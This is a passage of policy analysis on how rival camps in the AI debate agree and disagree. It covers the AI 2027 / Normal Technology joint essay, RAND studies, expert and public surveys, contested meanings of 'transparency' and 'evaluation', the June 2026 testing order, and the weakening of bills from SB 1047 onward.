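If agreement among the camps raises an analyst's belief that a goal has scenario robustness, a lack of agreement must lower it. In the first version of the example, the camps fail to agree on 30 of the 60 goals with scenario robustness and on 98 of the 140 others. When they don't all accept a goal, the analyst's belief falls from 0.3 to 0.23. In the stricter version, where agreement on a goal without scenario robustness is rare, it falls to 0.18. This is a much smaller change than the rise to 0.81 when the camps agree, because they fail to agree on most goals that are specific and costly.

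How much an objection should lower the belief that a goal has scenario robustness also depends on which camp objects. Suppose one camp objects to 80 per cent of goals with scenario robustness and 90 per cent of those without it. Its objection lowers the belief only from 0.3 to 0.28. Another camp objects to 10 per cent of goals with scenario robustness and 60 per cent of those without it, so its objection lowers the belief from 0.3 to 0.07. An analyst who dismisses every objection as self-interest would miss the second camp's warning. Giving every objection equal weight would let the first camp discredit almost any goal.

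An objection can also reflect a camp's forecast rather than a fault in the goal or a threatened interest. In the earlier worked example, accelerationists reject verification research and secure data centres because they are confident that progress will be slow. An analyst comparing the scenarios would want to keep that confidence separate from the payoffs.

Among the objections to SB 1047, Dean Ball's doubts about the threat were relevant to how the bill would perform in different futures, but complaints about compliance costs or the limits of state authority had little bearing on that.

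The best response to an objector is to ask for a scenario in which the goal would do harm. If the objector can describe one, analysts can work out how the goal performs in it, and the objector's motives no longer matter. If the objector can point only to costs for their own company, the objection is mainly about who pays.

Sometimes an objector has both a personal interest and a good point. Suppose an investor in startups complains that licensing would leave only three companies able to train the most capable models. The investor has a motive to complain, because licensing would lose them money. But a government that wanted to seize power with AI would find it easier to take over three companies than thirty. Licensing scored zero in that scenario in the earlier example, and the investor's complaint is a reason to think the score was too high.

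## What opponents in the AI debate have agreed on

People who disagree about AI have tried several times to write down what they agree on. How much these documents show depends on who took part, what they had disagreed about and how much the text commits them to.

### A joint essay by rival forecasters

The most informative of them is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Asterisk published in November 2025. Three of its six authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had worked on *AI 2027* and expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, brought the group together.

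The essay began with a workshop in July 2025 hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen attended. Over two days the participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, and they rewrote it until everyone thought it represented their views.

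This makes the essay better evidence than a statement whose organisers set out to find agreement and dropped every awkward topic. Narayanan and Kapoor hadn't been trying to play down the differences, either. Two months earlier, they had included a section in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*. But the workshop seems to have been mostly about predictions, and nobody reports a similar search for policies on which the authors would disagree.

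Five of the essay's eleven points are forecasts. The other six concern policy:

- Alignment is unsolved, so people should fund research on it and treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside researchers.
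- Governments should build the expertise to track and evaluate AI.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Governments should look out for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI out of public view.

The essay introduces these points with a claim of scenario robustness, saying that many actions are sensible "in any possible future world". It then expresses a hope for acceptability, that policymakers will pass laws that people can broadly agree on, whatever the timeline. It does much more to support the hope than the claim. It doesn't compare the policies with alternatives or work out how each would perform in a list of futures. It comes closest on secrecy, where it argues that openness about AI development would help even if AI never automates its own research.

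The two sides also agree more about the extreme case than their titles suggest. By "strong AGI" they mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone developed and deployed it within a decade, the world would not be normal at all and their own view would have failed. Here the two sides differ mainly about how likely the scenario is, much like the camps in the earlier worked example, which had the same payoffs but different probabilities.

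All six authors want ways of controlling AI that would work even if nobody solves alignment, but here too they expect different results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these controls to help manage AI's effects and consider alignment a useful addition. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect the controls to help with weaker systems but to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment extremely important.

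Three of the six authors therefore recommend controls that they expect to fail in the future that worries them most. This is reasonable, because the controls may work in the meantime. But if the standard is preventing a catastrophe, these three support the controls without believing that they have scenario robustness. The authors would disagree openly as soon as they had to divide a funder's fixed budget between alignment and everything else.

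The essay also contains fewer independent opinions than it has authors, since the three from *AI 2027* work together, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Suppose each side is right about such policies 60 per cent of the time and judges independently. Their agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5², or 2.25, which would raise a probability of 0.3 to about 0.49. That is useful evidence, but it would leave the question open.

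### Who was missing

The authors' forecasts vary widely, but their political range is narrow, and none of them represents the accelerationists or the national-security hawks. Accelerationists' usual complaint about costs to startups would apply to the compulsory audits. Hawks' worry about what Beijing can read would apply to the authors' wish to inform the public quickly about the latest capabilities and safety incidents.

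Critics of the technology industry might also refuse to sign the joint essay. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series of critical perspectives on AI in education, rejects the framing that Narayanan and Kapoor brought to the essay. Somebody who thinks schools should refuse AI is unlikely to agree that its spread through the economy is generally good. The essay qualifies that claim by saying that nobody should ram AI into everything as fast as possible, but such a critic would object to the spread itself as well as its speed.

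### What 2026 did to the shared forecasts

The essay said AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. This forecast has held up well. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that models had started to saturate most major benchmarks.

The authors also thought that AI might still be failing at ordinary errands in 2029, such as booking a flight to Paris on a standard website. That forecast is still unresolved. When Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, it needed human help only once, and that was avoidable. But the forecast was about reliability across many tasks, and one success can't establish that.

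Another shared forecast has already failed, at least if mathematics counts as science. The authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

The forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 is no longer clearly shared. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had agreed to it "only barely", with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. At first the evidence seemed to favour slower progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

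Their timelines then began to shorten. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The dates changed only slightly in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

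The large change came on 10 November. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the effect of AI on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that stage a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it.

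A superhuman AI researcher isn't the same as strong AGI. But *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, so that camp can hardly still share the essay's expectation that the world of early 2029 will look basically like that of 2025.

### Whether the policy agreement depended on the forecasts

In 2025 the two sides expected much the same things to happen over the next few years. Their agreement on near-term policies was therefore a weaker test of whether those policies would work across different scenarios than their long-run differences suggest. Their expectations for 2027 have since diverged, so the same policies now face a harder test.

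Most of the policy points don't logically depend on when strong AGI arrives. Disclosure, whistleblower protection and caution about critical systems make sense whether it is two years away or fifty, though the warning about a secret intelligence explosion becomes more urgent if one could happen next year. There is also some sign that the *AI 2027* side still wants openness, since the plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 would make all AI research public, which goes far beyond the joint essay.

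Some of the benefits depend on timing. A government that needs three years to hire technical experts would gain a lot from them if progress is slow, but they would arrive too late if AI research speeds up sharply in 2027.

Diffusion is the point of agreement most open to challenge. One argument for it is that widespread use teaches people AI's strengths and weaknesses while AI is still mostly a tool. But if much more capable and possibly misaligned systems arrive soon, companies that have handed over more of their work to AI could be harder to protect. The authors could reply that they also endorsed caution about critical systems, but they would then have to decide where diffusion should stop, which the essay doesn't specify.

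### The missing quadrant

On the same November day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), two of whom co-wrote the joint essay, announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They placed its outlook on a chart with two axes. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects, such as regulation and the slow pace at which organisations change.

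People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's harshest critics. These executives and critics share a forecast but want opposite policies, since the critics mainly want to slow AI down. This is the reverse of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a policy but disagree about the reasons for it.

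People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want to limit AI's adoption. STABL's founders want to take seriously both the bottlenecks and what AI could do. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years. Someone who wants to protect existing institutions may stop there, but the founders would ask whether researchers could safely do more of the testing by computer.

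This states a position, and nobody from either group it criticises signed it. It is still useful for checking the joint essay, because it shows what Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise when they don't need the *AI 2027* authors' agreement. They treat alignment as only one of many defences and say that resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, has to become central. The AI Futures Project's plan, by contrast, would delay superintelligence until 2040. The two groups can support the same disclosure rules and still disagree about the main thing governments should do.

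However, they have moved closer on one question. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want to measure progress towards that automation. In their first results, which point in the opposite direction from METR's, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The two sets of results may be compatible, because an AI system can greatly speed up human researchers without being able to do open-ended research alone. Both groups had already agreed in the joint essay to develop measurements that would help tell their two futures apart.

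### RAND's search for common ground

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI wants to move the debate beyond disagreements about definitions. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) argues that humanity needs two things to realise AI's benefits. One is an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own affairs. The other is a global security architecture that keeps rival powers stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem.

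The paper proposes common ground but does not report anyone agreeing to it. Its five authors wrote for policymakers, strategists and researchers, and did not need a hawk or a safety advocate to sign it. The two prerequisites are also general enough for both to accept. "Stability" could mean an American lead that deters China to a hawk and a treaty to stop the race to a safety advocate.

The paper did attract interest in China. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version for a research centre at Fudan University, highlighted its argument that neither Washington nor Beijing wants a future in which it can no longer determine its own course. Probably no government would want that. But Washington may think its lead in chips protects its self-determination, and Beijing may think the same lead threatens China's. The Fudan editors attribute the views to the original authors alone, so the translation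 is not evidence of Chinese agreement.

An earlier RAND exercise provides better evidence, although its subject was narrower. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants faced an invented AI crisis and debated it before a simulated National Security Advisor. They disagreed about whether competition with China or safety should come first, but agreed that the government should be able to assess AGI developments quickly. People with different priorities were responding to the same events, and they settled on something a government could build. However, officials in the invented crisis needed information quickly, which may have made this ability seem more valuable than it would in other scenarios.

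### What surveys of experts add

A survey can measure support for each goal separately, without anyone having to negotiate a text. In October and November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent one to 229 people and received 107 replies. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals. It defined an intermediate goal as something more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In global health, developing cheaper malaria vaccines would be an intermediate goal.

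The public announcement doesn't give the ranking of the goals or the spread of the answers. Rethink Priorities put those in a separate folder, which was first available on request and has been open to anyone with the link since July 2023, with a policy on how readers may share the information. Even unanimous support for a goal would have shown little about whether the different camps would accept it, because the organisers deliberately left most of the other camps out of the sample. They invited people who knew about "longtermist" AI governance, which focuses on AI's effects on the very long-term future.

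The survey also asked respondents for their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage AI well, and how large they thought the risk was and when they expected transformative AI to arrive. An analyst with the individual answers could still check whether people who expected transformative AI soon wanted to fund the same goals as people who expected it late. If they did, support for those goals would at least not depend on one timeline.

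The following year, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a wider group for *New Survey*, asking 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. Many of the practices had overwhelming support, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. Support from company staff carries some weight because their employers would have to do the work. But an expert who agrees that companies should assess risks before release may not agree that a regulator should be able to stop the release.

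*Expert Survey* (2025), on priorities for AI reliability and security research, found a similar preference for testing. Forecasting AI's capabilities ranked first, and six of the ten most promising areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. "Promise" was importance multiplied by tractability, each scored out of five, so an area scoring 3 for importance and 4 for tractability would rank above one scoring 5 and 2. Respondents rated eight other areas as highly important but not tractable for $10 million over two years. A high rank therefore partly reflects what researchers can do cheaply and soon, and the most important work may rank lower.

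### Agreement among the public

Politicians in both American parties care more about voters than about think-tank essays. Caridi-Doyle, a researcher at RAND, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults and found that they very strongly favour monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Caridi-Doyle then asked them which of six kinds of institution they would trust to do it.

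Large majorities usually have to cross party lines. If a country divides evenly between two parties and a share m of all voters supports something, support in the less favourable party must be at least 2m − 1. That minimum is 60 per cent when overall support is 80 per cent, and 40 per cent when it is 70. Independents complicate the calculation, but overall support above 75 per cent would be hard to reach without a majority in both parties.

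What voters agree on is less clear. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) found a consensus among the American and European publics that AI requires careful management, but concluded that developers, policymakers and others still had to find out what kind of management or regulation would satisfy the public. Parties also don't correspond to the camps in the AI debate. A voter who has never thought about chip exports may want oversight, and a committee funded by accelerationists may still block the bill that would provide it.

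### The cases compared

| Case | Who took part | What they differed on | How specific the text was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint essay, Asterisk | Six researchers, including three from *AI 2027* and two from the normal-technology side | How fast and how far AI will go, and whether controls will hold | Named measures, without thresholds, penalties or budgets |
| Common-ground paper, Predd and colleagues | Five RAND researchers | They addressed other people's disagreements | Two broad prerequisites |
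| Crisis exercises, Predd and colleagues | Invited participants | Whether China or safety comes first | One government ability, without an agency or legal powers |
| Missing quadrant, Kapoor and colleagues | Three founders of one organisation | Little, since they share an outlook | Four theses and a research agenda |
| Intermediate goals, Rethink Priorities | 107 people who work on or know longtermist AI governance | The survey asked about plans, risk and timing | 53 goals, each broader than an intervention |
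| Safety practices, Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts from companies, universities and civil society | Employers and interests | 50 practices for AI companies |
| Research priorities, *Expert Survey* | AI specialists | Which research looks most promising | Research areas, scored for a $10 million budget |
| Oversight poll, Caridi-Doyle | 2,000 American adults | Party, among much else | Oversight in general, then six institutional options |
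| Management poll, Dreksler and colleagues | American and European publics | Country and politics | "Careful management" |

The most common goal is the ability to find out what AI systems can do. The joint essay says governments should have this ability, and participants in RAND's exercises wanted the same. Two of the three surveys of experts found support for the testing that would provide it, and a16z has also suggested such testing. These groups' priorities differ enough that their agreement counts as evidence, though many of the researchers know one another's work.

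None of them had to settle the terms on which a government would get this ability. A tester needs access to models before release, and somebody has to decide whether developers must grant it, who sees the results and what happens when a model fails. Hawks may want the results kept secret, while the joint essay calls for publishing them. Accelerationists may accept a test that only produces a report but oppose one that can delay a product.

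## Shared labels with different content

Nearly everyone in the AI debate supports "transparency", and many support "evaluation". Neither word specifies what a company would have to do. Each has several possible meanings, unlike an applause light, which has none, so each camp can support the word by assuming its own meaning.

### Three accounts of ambiguity

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), by the philosopher W. B. Gallie, describes words such as "art" and "democracy", whose proper use people never stop disputing. People use these words as praise, and the things they describe have many parts. One person may call a country democratic because voters can remove the government, and another because citizens take part in running it. Gallie thought both could have good arguments, so a dictionary would not settle the dispute. On his account, the camps will keep disputing what counts as transparency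 even after a legislature defines it.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) studied the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley. Its scientists wanted evidence about evolution, its amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of Californian nature, and trappers wanted to be paid. They cooperated anyway because they all worked with what Star and Griesemer called "boundary objects", such as specimens and maps, which each group could use in its own way but everyone could still recognise. The museum's director also insisted on standard notes about where and when a collector caught each animal. On this account, people who disagree can keep working together if what they share has a fixed part that everyone must get right. The word "transparency" has no such part, though a standard form for reporting AI incidents might.

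In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), Eric Eisenberg argued that people in organisations are often vague on purpose. A vague goal lets members with different views feel that they share it, leaves room to change course, and allows a leader to deny an unwelcome interpretation. His account predicts that anyone who needs support from rival audiences will choose vague words and resist defining them.

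Asking for a definition helps show which account fits a given case. People in one of Gallie's disputes will offer a definition and defend it. People who are being strategically vague will avoid offering one, and people who share a good boundary object may say they don't need one.

### What each camp means by transparency

For AI ethics advocates, transparency mainly concerns training data and the people a system affects. The groups that signed the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) were worried about AI in hiring, housing, healthcare, policing and financial services. Someone with these worries would want a landlord to disclose that software had rejected a tenant, and would want to know how the software treats similar applicants.

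Safety advocates want to know about dangerous abilities and how developers are managing them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that large developers publish a safety framework, a "system card" for each major release and a risk report at least every six months. These would cover biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research. The rejected tenant would learn nothing useful from these documents. Under "transparency", Anthropic also proposes that developers report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days, but it wants those reports exempt from public-records laws, which would keep them secret from the public.

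National-security hawks worry about what Beijing can read, so they have reason to go further in that direction. The transparency that suits them best is giving officials classified access to a model before its release.

Accelerationists can accept disclosure as a substitute for licensing. OpenAI takes a similar position on releases, although it wants more regulation than most accelerationists do. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that developers publish safety frameworks and the findings of government evaluations, but keep the decision about whether to release a model. Anthropic considers transparency insufficient on its own and wants some way to block or deter dangerous releases. Both companies would require a published safety framework, but OpenAI treats it as part of an alternative to government approval, while under Anthropic's approach it could become part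 of the case for stopping a release.

| Camp | What developers disclose | Who learns it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics advocates | Training data and effects on people | The public, especially those affected | To challenge unfair treatment |
| Safety advocates | Safety plans, test results and incidents | The public and a government agency | To notice danger in time to act |
| National-security hawks | The model itself, before release | Officials with security clearance | To prepare defences without informing rivals |
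| Accelerationists | Basic facts or test findings | Customers and the public | To avoid licensing |

A single law could satisfy the first two camps by requiring both kinds of disclosure. Legislators would find it harder to reconcile public test results with secret ones, or disclosure as a substitute for licensing with disclosure as preparation for it.

A small calculation shows how far agreement on a word can exceed agreement on its content. Suppose a word has four readings, and each of four camps has a 40 per cent chance of accepting any one of them, independently of the rest. A camp supports the word if it accepts at least one reading. The probability that all four camps support the word is:

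(1 − 0.6⁴)⁴ ≈ 0.57

The probability that there is at least one reading they all accept is:

1 − (1 − 0.4⁴)⁴ ≈ 0.10

The camps would agree on the word more than half the time, but on a particular meaning for it only about one time in ten. These numbers are invented, and a real camp might refuse to support a word if it feared another camp's reading would win.

### Evaluation and the order of June 2026

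According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, a consensus is emerging across countries that AI evaluation needs to improve. The post leaves open whether evaluation should be voluntary or mandatory. This was one of the main disagreements in the United States when President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models on 2 June 2026.

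The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is called, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

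- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help choose the partners that get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure

The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model could fall below the threshold and still be biased or hard to control.

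Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical order in May. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump cancelled the ceremony after technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". The final version cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Transformer reported that Sacks then tried to present the order as a win.

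Readers of the same text disagreed about whether it did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said it was not actually voluntary and feared that officials would extend their control to other parts of AI development.

Dean Ball thought the order was preparing the infrastructure for a licensing regime, and called it "egregious" that the administration was classifying the details. He doesn't object to government testing as such. He and a co-author proposed a voluntary scheme, discussed in Lawfare, in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would examine models.

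The policy analyst Dave Kasten called the 30-day review a "reasonable compromise" but asked what the government would learn about powerful models that companies use internally. Anthropic had released Mythos, a model that can find severe flaws in major browsers and operating systems, to its own staff about a month before the government knew of it. Under the order, developers may ask about a model still in development, but the access period is tied to the model's release to outside partners, so a company could use a model internally for months without starting that period.

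OpenAI agreed to comply with the order, but its own plan differs. The plan would require the most capable models to undergo CAISI's evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also proposes periodic outside assessments that would cover internal use, which would partly answer Kasten's question.

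Ball called OpenAI's plan reasonable because he thought a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests would be less likely to turn the tests into licensing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about AI catastrophe, quotes him in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* but doubts that the formal limits matter so much. If a test showed serious danger, Mowshowitz expects the government would act whether or not it had specific authority, and the leading developers would cooperate.

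Events soon supported the view that "voluntary" described the order's text better than its effects. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears. That day, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The foundation, where Ball is a senior fellow, considers this licensing in practice, as does the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics.

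A writer for Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permitting scheme with no basis in statute. But somebody has to sue first, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to comply.

The administration finished the framework on 1 August but didn't publish it. It showed the document to selected companies, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that it largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. The administration had agreed in September to produce documents after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, but it later declined to release key ones, according to The Information.

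In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They appealed to democratic accountability, safe innovation and the American lead over China. The signatories may want very different things from AI testing, but they asked for the same document. This is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, and it is much more specific than a joint call for transparency would have been.

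### Two institutes with new names

In 2025 the British and American governments both took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI testing bodies. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images. The institute kept its work on chemical, biological and cyber risks. It also continued to address the safety camp's concerns, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

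The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with regulation, and his department told CAISI to look for security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which included how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Much of the earlier work continued under the new name. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI tests models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, a process that began under President Biden.

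The work therefore changed less than the new names suggest, but the changes did not affect the camps equally. Hawks gained tests of Chinese models, and safety advocates kept much of the testing they wanted. An ethics advocate who had supported the British institute because "safety" could include bias lost that reason.

### The specification test

An analyst can test whether camps agree on more than a label by rewriting the label as a provision that specifies who tells what to whom, when, and with what consequence. The analyst then asks each camp again, separately, whether it would accept that provision.

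The table below compares three versions of "evaluation". The last column describes one of several enforcement options that Anthropic offers, not a settled proposal.

| | June 2026 order | OpenAI's plan | An option from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers that volunteer | Developers of the most capable models | Developers above set levels of computing power and of revenue or research spending |
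| Tells what | Gives access to a model with advanced cyber abilities | Submits the model and its safeguards for testing | Gives access to its models and unredacted risk reports |
| To whom | Federal agencies | CAISI, with findings then made public | An independent evaluator, who publishes a review that a government agency can use |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Before public release, within a legal deadline | Regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment |
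| Consequence | None in the text | Penalties for not complying, but no power to block release | Fines or a ban on deploying further models |

Ball rejects the voluntary scheme in the first column and accepts the mandatory one in the second. He cares less about compulsion than about which agency does the testing and whether it works in secret. Someone who asked him only whether he supported "voluntary evaluation" could have missed this.

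The test can also reveal agreement between rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic differ over blocking releases, but both would require outside assessment, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and would give outsiders some information about models in internal use. They also differ over preemption. OpenAI wants a federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework.

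A provision may still contain vague words. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, points out that OpenAI doesn't define "severe risk", although several of the proposed duties depend on the term. The commentary compares "critical safety incident" with similar wording in a 2022 American cybersecurity law, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Anthropic does define "critical safety incident", and its definition includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and deception by a model that seriously raises the risk of catastrophe. The analyst should keep rewriting the provision until an official could tell whether a company had complied.

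The "consequence" row needs particular care because the text may not describe what happens in practice. The order has no penalty for refusing, but the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 suggest that a company could face consequences anyway. The analyst should therefore ask each camp what it expects to happen to a developer that refuses. If one camp expects nothing to happen and another expects the government to keep the model off the market, they are agreeing to different policies even if they accept the same text.

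If every camp accepts the same detailed provision, vague wording no longer explains their agreement, though low cost or a bargain still might.

### A defence of ambiguity

Insisting on this much detail too early could prevent governments from building anything. The American institute is the best example of why some things should be left open. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Amazon, software trade bodies and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley signed a joint letter supporting it. More than 20 technology entrepreneurs and executives signed another letter, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's press release about it included a comment that programmes like the institute were "squarely on the pro-innovation side". The institute then survived a change of government, and by mid-2026 it had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

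A founding law that tied the institute to one camp's purposes might have given the next administration a reason to close it. This is speculation, since a clear legal mandate could also have made the institute harder to close. But the broad purpose of measuring what models can do seems to have helped, because the new administration could redirect the existing staff instead of hiring new people.

Some details also cannot be settled in advance. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and a law that fixed a poor test could be hard to change. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes a related case for letting industry standards develop through practice, arguing that government licensing could end up protecting established companies. It concludes that government should not vet models at all, but the point about learning from practice also applies to a public testing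 body.

The main danger is that whoever holds power later will decide what the vague words mean. This happened with the June order, when people argued in public about a voluntary framework that officials then completed in private and showed to selected companies. Ambiguity is easier to defend when the people who accepted the original wording can see and contest how officials interpret it.

The risk of agreeing while the content is unsettled also depends on what a camp gives up. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could pass OpenAI's preemption provision before the evaluation methods and qualified assessors exist, leaving a period with neither working state laws nor a working federal system. A safety advocate can reasonably accept a vague mandate for CAISI in exchange for a budget that Congress can revise next year. Giving up state laws for the same mandate is much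 riskier, because those laws would be gone whatever "evaluation" turned out to mean.

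## How goals are weakened until nobody objects

A camp that cannot win agreement on a strict law can leave the wording vague, or keep it clear and ask for less. Asking for less leads to dilution, the weakening of a goal until no party objects to it. The specification test does not detect dilution, because every camp may fully understand a weak law. To find it, an analyst has to compare the text with earlier versions and work out what the removed parts would have done.

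### The least willing party

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this mechanism the "law of the least ambitious programme" in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), a study of the north-east Atlantic. When nothing can happen unless every significant party agrees, he argued, the parties will do no more than the least enthusiastic of them accepts. The law also assumes that the parties judge the measure only on its own merits, so nobody can win a reluctant country's consent by offering it something else.

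George Tsebelis developed a more general theory in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that can block any change by refusing to agree. For an American federal law, the veto players are the House, the Senate and usually the president. Tsebelis argued that as veto players become more numerous and further apart in their views, fewer changes will suit them all, and often they will pass no law.

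Suppose laws for frontier developers range in strictness from 0 (no law) to 10, and each camp prefers whichever option is closest to its ideal. The accelerationists' ideal is 2, and the other three camps' ideals are 5 or higher. The strictest law all four camps can agree on is 4, because accelerationists would rather have no law than anything stricter. If accelerationists write the bill, the result may be weaker still, since they can offer 2 and the other camps will prefer that to no law.

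Anyone who insists that a policy be acceptable to every camp in the AI debate treats each camp as if it had a veto, though none formally does, and should expect results like those Underdal described.

### Scope, enforcement and price

A bill's supporters can narrow its scope by leaving out some developers, models or dangers. They can weaken its enforcement with lower fines, later deadlines or fewer powers for the regulator. They can also make a concession on another issue, such as preemption.

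How much each of these changes matters depends on the scenario. Exempting small companies does little harm if the danger comes from a few very large models, but more if criminals can do serious damage with a small one. A low fine may be enough for a company that cares about its reputation in a calm market, but in a race the same company might treat it as a cost of staying ahead. A concession made to win agreement can also leave the goal intact, or even win support for a stronger version of it, while doing harm elsewhere.

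### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The sponsors of California's SB 1047 weakened it before the final vote in 2024. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The bill still barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. It also required them to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. Safety groups and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Anthropic concluded that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed it.

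Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill despite the sponsors' concessions. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

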